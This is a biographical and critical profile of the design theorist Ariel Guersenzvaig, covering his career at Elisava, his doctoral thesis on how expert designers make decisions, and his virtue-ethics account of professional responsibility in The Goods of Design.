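# Ariel Guersenzvaig: from design practice to design ethics at Elisava, Barcelona

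## Career and present roles

Ariel Guersenzvaig is a designer turned scholar who teaches design theory and ethics at Elisava, Barcelona School of Design and Engineering. His best-known work is *The Goods of Design* (2021), a book on professional ethics for designers. He also writes on the ethics of artificial intelligence and of autonomous weapon systems, which can identify and attack a target without human intervention. He came to these subjects from commercial interaction design, and around 2018 he still worked as a consultant while teaching.

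Interaction design covers the structure and behaviour of a digital product or service and the steps people take to use it. In an online shop, the interaction designer works out what a visitor sees first, how many steps lie between picking an item and paying for it, and what happens when a payment fails. User experience design is broader, covering a person's whole experience of a product or service and including research with the people who will use it. Professional ethics covers the duties, aims and character traits that belong to a particular profession. Doctors, for example, have a duty as doctors to keep their patients' secrets, in addition to what they owe people in general. In his book, Guersenzvaig tries to work out what designers owe as designers.

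### From publishing to design firms

His first degree was in publishing, from the University of Applied Sciences of Amsterdam. The fullest account of his career after that is an older Elisava staff page, *Dr. Ariel Guersenzvaig*, which probably dates from about 2018, the year of its "most recent publications". It lists many posts without dates, so the chronology of his early career has to come from other sources, and parts of it remain vague.

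Guersenzvaig worked as an interaction designer at the studio SQR. The earliest entry on his page in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, is a three-page piece from 2002 in the magazine *Interactions*, titled after the studio. He was also a partner in several user experience firms, where he directed and carried out projects for large Spanish and European companies. Elisava does not name the firms or the clients. In the acknowledgments to his doctoral thesis, *Design rationality revisited* (2013), he thanked Sal Atxondo as his "former business partner", so that partnership had ended by April 2013. The thesis also uses his commercial projects as case material.

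Alongside his client work, he was executive director of the Design Observatory of the FAD, a Barcelona association for the promotion of arts and design. He also sat on the board of ADG-FAD, the association's branch for art directors and graphic designers. Again, there are no dates for these posts. They are relevant because his later argument concerns designers as a profession, and he had seen from the inside how that profession organised itself.

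### The doctorate and the master's in ethics

He began his academic training in design at the University of Barcelona, where he took a diploma of advanced studies in design research, which completed the first stage of a doctorate in the old Spanish system. Two professors there, Miquel Mallol and Josep M. Martí, encouraged him when the idea for his thesis first came up, "several years" before he finished it.

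Guersenzvaig took his doctorate at Winchester School of Art, part of the University of Southampton, with a thesis dated April 2013 on how designers make decisions. He presented it as research from within the field, by someone who was both "a designer and a design educator". Ryan Bishop was his main supervisor, and Daniel Cid was his local supervisor in Barcelona. While finishing the thesis, Guersenzvaig was also helping to run a master's programme at Elisava, and he thanked his co-coordinator, Rosa Llop, for taking on extra work during that time.

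None of Guersenzvaig's profiles gives a date for his master's degree in ethics from the University of Birmingham, which would help to settle when he turned from the psychology of design to its ethics. His staff page of about 2018 lists the degree, as does the author's note in *AI as a Design Material* (Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig, 2019), so he held it by 2019 at the latest and probably by 2018. Elisava gives the subject as ethics, while World IA Day's *Ariel Guersenzvaig*, a speaker's profile for an information architecture event, gives it as ethics and philosophy of religion.

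His publications suggest that he turned to ethics sometime between 2013 and 2018. The Birmingham degree may have been part of that turn, though he could have taken it earlier. In 2013 he was finishing a thesis on decision making and writing with Ferran Adell about big data and the visualisation of information. In 2018 he published a paper on the ethics of autonomous weapons, and a paper on justice in algorithmic decisions appeared online. The Elisava page from about that time lists the ethics of design and technology first among his three lines of research, ahead of design theory and method (the field of his doctorate) and service design. The change may have been more gradual than it looks from his titles, because the thesis already has a philosophical strand on what designers should count as rational in a decision.

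### Elisava and its two universities

Sources on Guersenzvaig list Elisava under two different universities because the school changed its affiliation. A World IA Day profile, written when he still expected his book to come out in 2020, places it under Pompeu Fabra University. Elisava has since moved to the University of Vic – Central University of Catalonia (UVic-UCC).

The foundations behind the school and the university signed the agreement on 3 November 2020. UVic-UCC described the change as a step up for Elisava, which opened in 1962 as Spain's first design school, because it would go from being an affiliated centre to a full part of a university, with a say in its governing bodies. Elisava kept its own management, staff and legal independence. According to UVic-UCC's *We are a consolidated university*, it became the university's seventh faculty, the Faculty of Design and Engineering,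 in September 2021. UVic-UCC's annual report for that first year, *Memòria del curs 2021-2022* (2023), records 2,459 students and 121 teachers at the faculty and includes both Guersenzvaig and Llop in the staff list. UVic-UCC is Guersenzvaig's current affiliation, and he uses it on his recent papers.

His job title varies across sources. The staff page of about 2018 lists him as "Assistant Professor", and the World IA Day profile, from 2020 at the latest, lists him as "senior lecturer". By March 2021 he was "Professor of Design Theory" in Mozilla Festival's *Ariel Guersenzvaig* (2021), and the same title appears in the notes to a podcast interview, SOUR's *A Conversation About Ethics, Technology, and Design ft. Ariel Guersenzvaig* (2025). Elisava's current page, *Ariel Guersenzvaig*, lists him as "professor", which is the title to use now.

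Some of the variation in his titles is probably due to translation, since the Catalan *professor* and Spanish *profesor* cover university teachers of any rank. The author's note in the Catalan version of Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig's 2019 article, *La intel·ligència artificial com a material de disseny*, already describes him as a *professor universitari*, at a time when English profiles were using more junior titles. He may also have been promoted.

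### Programmes and courses

For years he ran programmes as well as teaching on them. In 2013 he was coordinating a master's with Llop, and by about 2018 he was running Elisava's master's in the design and management of user experience and digital services, a professional programme close to his former trade. In 2019 he was also directing Elisava's official master's in Design and Communication, which gives its graduates access to doctoral study, and a professional master's in project management and design for the internet. The last of these may be the user experience programme under another name, since their subjects overlap a good deal. He also taught as a visiting professor at Pompeu Fabra and at the Technical University of Catalonia.

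He still directed the user experience master's in May 2022, according to Torrent (2022), a student who took his short course on design ethics that spring. In *design_ethics*, Torrent recalled that the sessions began with basic questions about what technology is, what part it plays in people's lives and who counts as a designer. The class then covered the ways a design can steer people, from nudges (small changes to how a choice is presented) through persuasion and seduction to coercion. One example was "unpleasant design", such as benches built so that nobody can sleep on them. For the assignment, students had to apply the questions to their own projects and consider the best and worst cases, including whom the project would affect and what it would look like in twenty years.

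Elisava's current page mentions no directorship. It has him leading two courses, both in master's programmes on artificial intelligence that other people direct.

The first course, Ethics of Technology and Design, belongs to the Master in Design for Responsible AI (MDRAI). Elisava created the programme with IAM, a research and strategic design lab, and offered it in 2021–22, before ChatGPT came out. Andrés Colmenares of IAM directs the programme, which is part-time and mostly online, with three stays in Barcelona. It is for working professionals from design, engineering, business, policy and other fields. The 2026–27 timetable in Elisava's *MDRAI → Master in Design for Responsible Ai* doesn't list a course with the exact title given on Guersenzvaig's profile. The nearest match is "Applied AI Ethics: Philosophy of technology in practice". Its students start with two old disputes, over whether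 tools are morally neutral until somebody uses them and whether technology drives social change more or less on its own. They then study ethical theories, including deontology (ethics built on duties), care ethics (built on relationships and dependence) and Buen Vivir, a Latin American idea of living well in community and with nature. Finally, they apply the theories through impact assessments, exercises in professional ethics and "mediation analysis", the study of how a technology shapes what its users perceive and do.

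The second course, AI Ethics and Philosophy, is part of the Master in Applied AI for Arts and Design (MAIAD), which Pau Garcia, Marta Handenawer and Paadín direct. The programme is for artists, designers, architects and coders, who apply with a portfolio and attend in person. In the 2026–27 plan, Elisava's *MAIAD → Master in Applied AI for Arts and Design*, the ethics course is in the opening module, between a technical history of AI and the writing of a personal manifesto. Its guiding question is "How to check AI's values?", and students examine the power structures and value systems built into AI technologies and their social and political consequences.

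As the two courses show, he mostly teaches people who make or commission things and need some philosophy to do it well. On the school's website, he says that he teaches and writes about how to think critically about technology, and reads "a lot of very stupid stuff about AI for a living".

### Collaborators

His main collaborator is David Casacuberta, a philosopher at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. Their connection goes back at least to Guersenzvaig's thesis, which Casacuberta did not supervise but read and commented on at various stages. Guersenzvaig reserved his "most profound indebtedness" for him. They later became co-authors, and four of the seven journal articles that dblp lists for Guersenzvaig since 2018 are with Casacuberta. These range from a paper on algorithmic justice to their latest, *Disembodied creativity in generative AI* (Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig, 2025), on creativity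 and text prompts. Guersenzvaig wrote two of the seven alone. His position papers on artificial intelligence therefore often present joint views, and it is not always possible to tell which of the two men an argument started with.

Cristian Moyano-Fernández joined the pair for an article on explanations in machine learning, and the three co-wrote, with eight others, a study of bias in AI systems used during the COVID-19 pandemic. Guersenzvaig and Javier Sánchez-Monedero wrote a short piece on AI research assistants.

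A computer science bibliography lists only part of his work. Elisava credits him with more than twenty papers and book chapters, and some of the collaborations closest to design are in the school's journal, *Temes de Disseny*. He wrote there in 2019 with Ramon Sangüesa, who teaches at the Technical University of Catalonia. Sangüesa had earlier headed technology research at Elisava and coordinated the Data Transparency Lab, an international research consortium. In 2024 Guersenzvaig wrote in the same journal with Bori Fehér and Jonathan Ventura about the role of designers in society.

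### Main publications

- 2002: "SQR"
- 2013: *Design rationality revisited: describing and explaining design decision making from a naturalistic outlook*
- 2018: "Autonomous Weapon Systems: Failing the Principle of Discrimination"
- 2019: "Using Dreyfus' legacy to understand justice in algorithm-based processes"
- 2019: "AI as a Design Material: Dealing with New Agencies"
- 2021: *The Goods of Design: Professional Ethics for Designers*
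- 2023: "Ethical assessments and mitigation strategies for biases in AI-systems..."
- 2024: "Can machine learning make naturalism about health truly naturalistic?"
- 2024: "Justificatory explanations in machine learning"
- 2025: "AI research assistants, intrinsic values, and the science we want"
- 2025: "Disembodied creativity in generative AI"

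## How expert designers decide: the doctoral thesis and the projects behind it

Guersenzvaig's 2013 thesis, *Design rationality revisited*, is about decision making, not professional ethics. He uses an instrumental idea of rationality, in which a person is rational if she picks suitable means to her ends. In chapter 3 he notes that acting morally may not always be a suitable means to someone's ends, but he leaves morality aside, as he says he will.

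The thesis is Guersenzvaig's answer to a puzzle he first met as a student. His teachers taught him to design in a fixed order: understand the problem, gather information, analyse it, generate solutions, evaluate them. Near graduation he noticed that he sometimes produced a rough solution first and gathered the information afterwards. He thought this made him a bad student, but his marks stayed good. Later, as a working designer, he usually described the orderly process to new clients and beginners, because the alternative made them uneasy. When he admitted that he and many other designers had trouble keeping to the order, they always asked how a solution could come before the information.

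His 2002 article on the studio SQR is an example of the orderly version. It accompanied a feature on his work in *Interactions* and describes four phases: discovery, concept, design and implementation. Discovery consisted of workshops with the client and ended in a statement of the product's purpose. The concept phase depended on the type of project. In a user-centred project, the team interviewed users and wrote "personas", fictional characters who represent types of user. In a marketing-driven project, an art director and a design team worked from branding and fashion, without direct contact with users. The design phase consisted of prototyping and usability testing, and implementation produced the working system.

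In his thesis, Guersenzvaig rereads the article and points out its hedges. The team "try to stick to" the phases but adapt them, discuss the client's brief instead of accepting it, and return to the design while building. He takes these as signs of opportunism, in which designers leave the plan when they see something promising. This interpretation relies heavily on a few phrases. For example, he cites the team studying users in their own surroundings "if possible", which may only mean that they couldn't always afford to.

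### The case for analysing first

The view he opposes is that a good designer completes the analysis first and then chooses by comparing options. Behind it stands expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics. A rational person lists the actions open to her, works out the possible outcomes of each, and takes the action with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_i p_i \, u(o_i)$$

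Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $o_i$ if she takes action $a$, and $u(o_i)$ is how much she values that outcome. If she values every extra pound equally, a 10% chance of £10,000 is worth £1,000 to her.

The design theorist John Christopher Jones called the corresponding picture of design "the designer as computer". In this picture, the designer fixes objectives and criteria in advance, finishes the analysis before looking for solutions, and then evaluates the results logically. A 1987 guideline from the German engineers' association VDI follows this pattern, with engineers specifying a product's functions before they generate any solutions.

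This view has good arguments behind it. Nobody can evaluate a solution that doesn't exist yet, and it is hard to recognise a solution without knowing the problem. Guersenzvaig calls this order a "logical imperative". Designers also get stuck on existing designs and on their own first ideas, and they tend to keep those ideas even after the goals have changed. More modern versions of the view therefore don't assume that designers calculate perfectly, and require only that they produce a range of alternatives and avoid settling too soon. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman also documented systematic errors in people who rely on rules of thumb, including experienced people. An airline paying for a new booking system therefore has some reason to want its designers to compare options.

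He replies that design problems are ill-defined. Briefs are vague, goals conflict, and designers discover much of what they need to know only when they try to solve the problem. If they had to define it completely before moving on, they would never leave the first step. He adds that the analytical methods had a poor record. Jones wrote in 1970 that there was little evidence that anyone, even their inventors, had used them successfully, and Gedenryd (1998), in *How designers work*, devoted a chapter to "The failure of design methods".

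The argument about the trapped designer works only against the strict version. A sensible analyst would write down provisional goals and revise them as she went. The remaining disagreement is about how much analysis should come before the first sketch and how many alternatives a designer should try. Logic won't settle either question, so it helps to look at what experts do.

### Recognising instead of comparing

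Guersenzvaig draws on naturalistic decision making, the branch of psychology that studies how experienced people decide in real settings. It took shape in the late 1980s around Gary Klein and others, who studied decisions with unclear goals, little time and something at stake. Klein (1993) had already written about its implications for design in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, but that line of work mostly helped designers build systems that suit how users decide. Guersenzvaig applies the framework to the designers themselves. He credits Linden Ball and colleagues with what was probably the first published attempt to do so, in 2001.

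The central model is the recognition-primed decision. An expert recognizes a familiar pattern from cues in a situation, and the pattern brings to mind a typical response. She imagines carrying it out. If it seems to work, she goes ahead; otherwise she adjusts it or tries another. She looks for the first option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing", so she may never find out whether there was a better one.

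The thesis uses examples about clothes. A woman who works in a formal office has to dress for a business reception, and because she knows this kind of event, she puts on a suit. When she is invited to a birthday reception, she doesn't know what kind of event it is, so she first finds out who is coming and at what time. On the way, she meets a friend wearing the same dress. She imagines the two of them arriving together and goes to buy a brooch and a scarf.

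The birthday invitation calls for sensemaking, which Guersenzvaig explains with a theory by Klein and colleagues. In this theory, a frame is an explanatory structure such as a story, a map or a script. One or two early facts suggest a frame, and the person uses it to decide which further facts matter. If some facts don't fit, she may doubt the frame, extend it or replace it. She stops when the facts and the frame fit well enough.

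All this depends on experience. For an account of how people acquire it, he turns to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who with Stuart Dreyfus described five levels of skill in 1986:

1. The novice follows taught rules, whatever the situation.
2. The advanced beginner still goes by rules but starts to notice features of the situation that bear on them.
3. The competent performer has more rules than she can handle, so she sorts information by its relevance to a longer-term goal and plans deliberately.
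4. The proficient performer sees the situation as a whole and senses what matters or looks wrong, but still uses analysis to decide what to do.
5. The expert sees what to do as well as what is going on. She analyses only when the situation is new or something looks off.

On this account, beginners need rules, but a person who always relies on them won't become an expert. Guersenzvaig draws the lesson for teachers that a student who makes good design decisions but can't explain them may be careless, or may be moving on to the intuitive levels, where much of her knowledge is tacit. It is less clear how a teacher could tell the difference. Guersenzvaig suggests treating explanation as a separate skill, with its own rules for beginners. He returns to Dreyfus in his later work on algorithms.

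### Joining the model to Cross's

Design research already had a good description of the behaviour that had puzzled him. Nigel Cross, one of the field's best-known authors, drew the design process as a loop between a "problem space" and a "solution space". The designer uses a partial understanding of the problem to produce an idea, learns more about the problem from what the idea implies, and repeats this until problem and solution match. Jane Darke had similarly argued in 1979 that designers start from a "primary generator", a small set of goals they impose on themselves. These goals lead to an early guess at a solution, and designers learn the requirements by testing that guess.

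Guersenzvaig keeps Cross's loop and adds three processes to explain what moves the designer around it. Her first idea comes from recognition. She frames the problem through sensemaking while she explores solutions, and she uses mental simulation to test ideas, from loose fragments to the complete design. So the early sketch that worried him as a student is a way of gathering information, because it shows the designer what she still needs to know.

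Guersenzvaig goes beyond Cross by offering an account of where the first idea comes from, but the support for it in the thesis is weaker. Much of it consists of tables that match findings about designers with concepts from Klein's field, and similar terminology doesn't test the findings or the concepts. Some of the matches are also loose. Bryan Lawson, the author of *How Designers Think*, found that experienced designers keep several lines of thought going at once. Guersenzvaig classes this as sensemaking and simulation, but it is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that experts pursue a single course of action. Lawson's lines of thought could concern different aspects of one design, such as its materials and its form, but "a single course of action" would then be a rather loose description.

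Better evidence comes from other people's research, which the thesis reports only briefly. Carmen Zannier and Frank Maurer studied twelve cases in 2006 and found that naturalistic decision making dominated, supported in some cases by classical comparison of options. A follow-up in 2007 found that the balance between the two depended on how the design problem was structured. These findings support the general approach but limit how widely it applies, because designers may compare options on some problems.

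### Three projects

#### The Van Gogh Museum shop

In 2002 Guersenzvaig worked on an online shop for the Van Gogh Museum in Amsterdam. He had designed online shops before and approached this one as another like them. His first sketch had three columns, much like Amazon's pages at the time, and he aimed to make products easy to find and buy. He also did some conventional analysis, such as breaking down the steps needed to buy something from competing shops.

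The research then showed that buying things in the museum's shop was a substantial part of a visit. He added categories such as "sunflowers", "friendship" and "Provence" alongside "books" and "posters", but the team, the client and several potential users still found the result dull. The client had no clear goals, but a workshop produced the goal "to deepen the product to create meaning". Starting from that, he began to think of the shop as an exhibition instead of a supermarket. The new pages had bigger pictures and less clutter, and the experience of looking mattered more than convenience.

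Of the three cases, this one best supports his model, because it shows one frame failing and another replacing it. It supports expert intuition less well, because the pattern he recognised was the wrong one, and it took users, colleagues and a client to change his mind. A defender of analysis could argue that asking first what the shop meant to visitors would have saved a round of work. Guersenzvaig would probably answer that nobody knew to ask until there was a dull design to react to. The project ran only once, so it can't show which view is right, and the thesis gives no sales figures or user measurements for the finished shop.

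#### The "la Caixa" staff website

In 2004 the Spanish savings bank "la Caixa" commissioned the design of a staff website on its intranet, which more than 20,000 employees used. The bank supplied a draft classification of its contents. Guersenzvaig had designed many intranets and quickly sensed that people would have trouble using this one, but he knew he could be wrong, and a hunch wouldn't persuade the client.

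He therefore ran a card sort. Each item in the classification went on a card, and nine employees arranged the cards into groups that made sense to them. Every employee did this twice, once with cards for websites and once with cards for links to articles, which gave eighteen arrangements. Software combined the results into a dendrogram, a tree diagram in which items that people often grouped together join early. Nearly everyone put certain items together, but other items were only weakly linked. The bank had sorted everything by theme, but he concluded that a mixture of themes and tasks would work better.

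Guersenzvaig combined intuition and analysis here much as his thesis recommends. He began with an intuitive doubt, and the card sort gave the employees a chance to contradict it. It is hard to say how good that chance was, because he set the number of groups himself, moving threshold lines on the screen until the balance looked right. He admits that another capable designer might have got a different result from the same data. The sample of nine people was also small, and he allows that it may have been biased. He defends the method as a way to reach a workable design, which is fair, but the same data were also used to convince the client that the old classification was wrong.

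#### The Iberia bookings redesign

Guersenzvaig drew up a Gantt chart, which shows tasks as bars along a calendar, for the 2006–2007 redesign of the bookings and special deals section of the airline Iberia's website. The team could not state all the goals at the start, so the chart included tasks for identifying them, such as studying the existing booking process, analysing server logs and running usability tests. Some results led to new tasks, and others forced the team to reschedule. He only sometimes amended the chart, and once work had begun it never quite matched what people were doing.

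Guersenzvaig reads the chart as the written record of a mental simulation, a snapshot of a plan that kept changing in people's heads. But the case is weak evidence for his view over its rival, because plans slip whichever theory of design is correct. The tasks he singles out also look like the ones a believer in analysis would schedule: study the current system, study the users, then settle the requirements.

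#### How much the cases can carry

Guersenzvaig did the work himself and interpreted it between six and eleven years later. He chose the projects for what they could illustrate, and confidentiality agreements ruled out much of his recent work. In an appendix he cites Lawson's warning that designers are so used to persuading clients that, in interviews, they make their decisions look more logical than they were. A designer who writes up his own projects with a theory already in mind could similarly make his decisions look more naturalistic than they were.

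Other methods were available, such as protocol analysis, in which designers think aloud while they work and researchers code what they say. Talking may disturb the thinking, but the method records what designers say as they make their decisions.

Guersenzvaig acknowledges that he ran no controlled experiments and that his findings don't generalise statistically. He says the cases are meant to show that the framework *can* explain expert design decisions. He calls his model "preliminary" and puts validating or rejecting it first on his list of future research. This limited claim holds up. But he also writes that the framework was "put to the test" in the three cases, which is too strong, because he never says what a designer would have had to do for it to fail.

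### The quarrel with Cross and Lawson

The thesis draws on Cross and Lawson throughout, although neither thought that psychology had much to offer design research. Lawson complained that cognitive scientists had built their theories on tidy puzzles, such as sums with letters in place of digits, which are nothing like design. Cross worried about outsiders who assume that there is "nothing special" about design and treat it as one more kind of problem solving. He wanted researchers to study design on its own terms, though he welcomed psychology in design education.

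Guersenzvaig finds Cross and Lawson's position "rather simplistic". He argues that they write as if psychology were a single school, when the naturalistic researchers had left the laboratory for the same reasons Cross and Lawson give. This seems right as an answer to Lawson, whose complaint about puzzles doesn't apply to researchers who study experts at work.

Cross's worry is harder to answer. Klein and colleagues first presented the recognition-primed decision model in a 1986 paper on rapid decisions at fires. A fire commander has very little time, and a good response is often one that has worked before. A designer may have weeks, and the client usually wants something that doesn't exist yet. Perhaps design is less special than Cross believed, or perhaps the model misses what is special about it. Guersenzvaig comes close to this difficulty when he says that a designer rarely just applies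 an old solution, and that sensemaking takes over from there. But sensemaking then has to account for nearly everything new in a design, and the thesis doesn't explain in much detail how it does so.

### Intuition as part of rationality

The most philosophical claim in the thesis is that intuition is part of rationality, so it makes no sense to oppose the two. Guersenzvaig uses Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". On this definition, a cue gives the expert access to something in memory that provides the answer. He points out that Klein and Kahneman both accept the definition, though they disagree about a great deal.

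If people are rational when they use suitable means to their ends, then a way of deciding is rational when it suits the task. Full analysis suits tasks with clear goals and a manageable number of options. Where the goals shift and the options are endless, trained recognition may suit better, and using it is then rational. Guersenzvaig thinks people see a conflict between recognition and rationality because they treat "rational" as a synonym for "analytical". Storkerson's *Naturalistic Cognition* (2010) had made a similar case to designers, arguing that everyday intuitive thinking is more rational than its reputation suggests.

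Guersenzvaig draws on Dreyfus, which is odd because Dreyfus called expert action "arational", outside the contrast between rational and irrational, and held that experts in familiar situations aren't really making decisions. Guersenzvaig wants the same behaviour to count as rational decision making. They may agree on what experts do and differ over what to call it, but Guersenzvaig doesn't work this out in the thesis.

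The bigger difficulty is knowing when to trust recognition. He restricts his claim to experts and says that intuition without a store of experience is "hollow", no better than a guess. But experience can teach the wrong lesson, as his own years of designing online shops did at first in Amsterdam, and a bad pattern feels much like a good one to the designer who recognizes it. He partly addresses this by advising designers to follow up parallels with earlier projects, but to test the resulting ideas through simulation and analysis before committing to them. This gives analysis a larger role than the attack on "analytical rationality" might suggest, and the advice is probably the most useful part of the thesis for a working designer.

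Guersenzvaig doesn't seem to have published the model as a journal article, and no published test or criticism of it has come to light. He returned to the theme in *Intimacy/integrity*, written with his usual co-author, Casacuberta. They start from oppositions that design researchers like to draw, including "intuitive" against "deliberate" and "rational problem solving" against "reflective practice", and try to bring these together within a single framework of styles of knowing.

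## Where designers' ethics should come from: The Goods of Design

In his thesis, Guersenzvaig set aside the question of what designers ought to do with their skill. He returned to it eight years later in *The Goods of Design* (2021), where he asks what ends designers should pursue and why they should care about how their work affects society and the environment. He answers that designers should develop their ethics from within design, as part of learning to do it well. The opposing view is that a profession needs written rules, which the public can read and the profession can enforce.

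### A profession without shared principles

Guersenzvaig starts from the influence designers have over other people's lives. In *Entangled in Technology* (2022), an interview with Taavi Hallimäe of the Estonian Academy of Arts, he gives the example of a revolving door, which keeps heat in the building but also keeps out many people in wheelchairs, whether or not the designer thought of them. Herbert Simon wrote that design is "concerned with how things ought to be", and Guersenzvaig concludes that designers shouldn't take their influence lightly. Yet they lack the kind of widely shared professional principles that teachers and nurses have.

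Guersenzvaig argues that designers need a professional ethics of their own, as accountants do, and not just the decency expected of everyone. In Fortune's *should designers adopt a code of ethics* (2019), a newsletter on business and design, the writer recalls a data scientist asking why designers should have "any greater expertise in ethics" than people in sales or accounting. The writer had no good answer. Guersenzvaig's answer is that designers need ethics specific to their profession, not greater expertise in ethics in general.

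This works only if design is a profession. In his book he describes professions as "moral projects", which require long training, have a strong intellectual component and provide society with something vital. He argues that design qualifies, citing the growth of design schools and people's dependence on designed things. Critics object that manipulation, consumerism and unintended consequences undermine any claim that design serves the public. Part of his reply, which is as much a hope as an argument, is that becoming a professional can itself turn a designer away from coercive sales techniques, habit-forming apps and products made to wear out early.

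In the interview he distinguishes "professional" from "technical" design. Both use much the same skills, and one person might do technical design one day and professional design the next. They differ in how much room the work leaves for caring about others. He compares this with cosmetic surgery, where some doctors say their equally certified colleagues are doing business, not medicine.

The distinction is useful, but it makes part of his case true by definition. If professional design is the kind that promotes other people's flourishing, it follows that professional designers should promote it. This leaves open why a designer whose employer pays for technical design should want to be a professional.

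### What codes of conduct contain

In the synopsis of a lecture he gave in Tallinn in April 2022, EKA's *The goods of design* (2022), Guersenzvaig grants that codes are useful for prompting discussion. But he complains that they "rarely go beyond generalities" such as preventing harm and respecting human rights.

For *Examining the Professional Codes of Design Organisations*, Buwert (2017) read the codes of fourteen organisations, from six countries and two international bodies, and sorted their contents into forty-one themes. All fourteen codes covered confidentiality, thirteen covered responsibility to clients, and twelve prohibited plagiarism. Eleven mentioned the environment, nine mentioned a general responsibility to society and the avoidance of harm, and only six mentioned human rights and unfair discrimination. Buwert warns that these counts don't show what designers value most, since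 a code may leave out what seems too obvious to mention.

Judging by the counts, Guersenzvaig seems about half right. Codes can be quite specific about clients, fees and rivals, but they tend to be vague about everyone else. The International Council of Design's *Professional Code of Conduct for Designers* (2020), for example, allows unpaid pitching for contracts "under no conditions", while on the side effects of new technology it asks designers to consider possible outcomes as best they can. But it also includes a fairly precise test for manipulation.

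There is a good case for codes, even vague ones. Buwert draws on Mark Frankel, who listed eight functions a code can serve. The public can learn from a code what to expect from a profession, and people can use it as an agreed standard for settling disputes. A code also deters misconduct. It protects a designer who refuses a client's demand, because she can cite it as evidence that her colleagues support her and she isn't just being difficult. A code is also easier to teach than good character, since a teacher can give it to students in their first week.

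### Virtue ethics and the idea of a practice

Virtue ethics starts from character. When someone is considering a lie, a virtue ethicist asks what an honest person would do, while a person who follows a rule against lying asks whether the statement would break it, and a utilitarian asks what the lie would lead to. Honesty here includes wanting to tell the truth and noticing when it matters. Aristotle thought people acquire such traits by practising them, much as they learn a craft, and that the traits are part of *eudaimonia*, a life that goes well as a whole.

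Guersenzvaig prefers this approach to utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty because he thinks those theories fail to motivate people, particularly professionals, to act well. A defender of rules could accept this and still think the rules were correct. The threat of expulsion from a professional body also gives professionals a motive to act well, though a less admirable one.

His version comes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who tied the virtues to practices, by which he meant complex, cooperative activities with their own standards of excellence. In MacIntyre's best-known example, a child who plays chess only to win sweets has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. Once she cares about what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill, cheating defeats her purpose. The sweets are an external good because she could get them in other ways, while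 the skill is an internal good because she can get it only by properly playing chess or something like it.

For designers, money and fame are external goods. Design needs both to survive, but neither defines it. Guersenzvaig's list of design's internal goods includes creativity, work within many constraints, teamwork, the joy of finding a solution, tact with difficult clients and the industriousness to finish a job. Good practitioners also extend the practice, improving its standards as they improve themselves.

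This list doesn't yield an ethics by itself. A team designing a slot machine could enjoy every good on it, including tact. In the interview, Guersenzvaig describes internal goods differently, as "necessarily" connected with promoting the flourishing of others. That description rules out the slot machine, but it depends on an idea of what design is for, which he has to defend separately.

### What design is for

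Guersenzvaig builds on the design theorist Richard Buchanan, who holds that design helps people carry out their own purposes. This can't be quite enough, because some purposes are terrible. One of Guersenzvaig's examples is the crisp, elegant uniforms of fascist regimes, which presumably served their wearers' purposes well. He says that when designers plan the things and places people live with, they should aim to "expand human capabilities" and so help others to flourish.

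"Capability" is a technical term associated mainly with the economist Amartya Sen. It means a real freedom to do or be something worthwhile, which requires both the ability and the opportunity. A woman who can read but has no time or energy left at the end of the day lacks part of the capability for reading. A dishwasher may give her the opportunity to read by saving her an hour of housework.

Designers can check their work against the formula. A well-made playground without shade in a hot climate fails, because children can't use it for much of the day. A cancer diagnosis service that treats patients too mechanically also fails, no matter how accurate its results are.

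It is less helpful when capabilities conflict. A banking app gives some customers more freedom but leaves those who relied on a clerk with less. Guersenzvaig accepts that people hold different and defensible views of a good life. He offers no formula for weighing these views and leaves that to the designer, so the outcome depends heavily on how well she judges.

### Responsibility as care

Guersenzvaig is more interested in responsibility as a virtue, a lasting readiness to feel responsible for others, than in the usual question of whom to blame after something has gone wrong. Following the philosopher Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist, he divides this virtue into care, moral imagination and practical wisdom. A responsible designer cares about the people her work will affect and about design itself. She imagines how the product will look to people the brief doesn't mention. She needs practical wisdom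 when she can't do everything she would like within the budget and deadline, and that wisdom includes accepting that some dilemmas have no clean solution.

Virtue ethics and the ethics of care have separate histories, so combining them needs some justification. Guersenzvaig tries to combine them, and *Designing a Future Worth Wanting* (2022), a paper that applies virtue ethics to human-computer interaction, also treats the two as highly compatible.

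For Guersenzvaig, the opposite of responsibility is thoughtlessness. He takes the idea from Hannah Arendt's account of Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the death camps and said he was following rules. The comparison is extreme for work such as laying out a web page, but it shows why Guersenzvaig distrusts an ethics that consists only of compliance.

It also leads to his answer to why anyone should bother. In *Design as Self-Enactment*, an AIGA Baltimore lecture, he presented responsibility as a form of "self-enactment". People shape who they become through what they do, and designers spend much of their lives designing. A designer who keeps building things she thinks are bad for people may learn not to care. He urges design students not to keep separate morals for home and work, because he thinks the split degrades them. He developed the theme with the design anthropologist Jonathan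 Ventura in a book chapter, *Designing as self-enactment* (2023).

This gives a designer a reason of her own to care, which a code can't easily do. On its own, that reason would be oddly self-centered, since the main thing wrong with a manipulative website is what it does to its users. Guersenzvaig avoids this problem as long as care for others comes first and the designer's own growth follows from it.

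### The big red button

In chapter 9 of the book, a fictional designer called Taylor has to add a "big red button" to a shopping website. The button starts the checkout by adding promotional items to the customer's cart, apparently to wear people down until they overspend. Taylor has moral doubts about it. The case is Guersenzvaig's, but applying the International Council of Design's code to it is this report's own illustration.

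Two clauses in the code are relevant. A tactic is "unduly manipulative" if it serves the client's aims instead of the user's benefit in a way that is "covert or non-explicit". Designers also shouldn't create anything that misleads people into "unknowingly acting against their own interests". If the button adds the items without making that clear, it violates both clauses. Taylor can work this out in five minutes and show her manager the page.

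Suppose, though, that the website lists every added item with its price and lets customers remove them one at a time, so nothing is hidden. The button still works by tiring people out, but it is much less clear that it breaks either clause, and a manager who had read the code could propose this version.

Guersenzvaig's approach does better here. Even with the prices listed, Taylor would still ask what shoppers are trying to do and whether the button leaves them more or less able to do it. She would also imagine a customer who is short of money or shopping at midnight, and ask what sort of designer she becomes by building such things.

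Taylor builds the button anyway. She could have resigned, built it for the pay and kept her conscience out of it, or argued at length with her superiors before giving in. In Guersenzvaig's account, she concludes that there may be no truly good outcome and goes ahead without pretending that her professional self is a different person. He credits her with integrity and thinks that how she reached the decision is "more crucial than the result".

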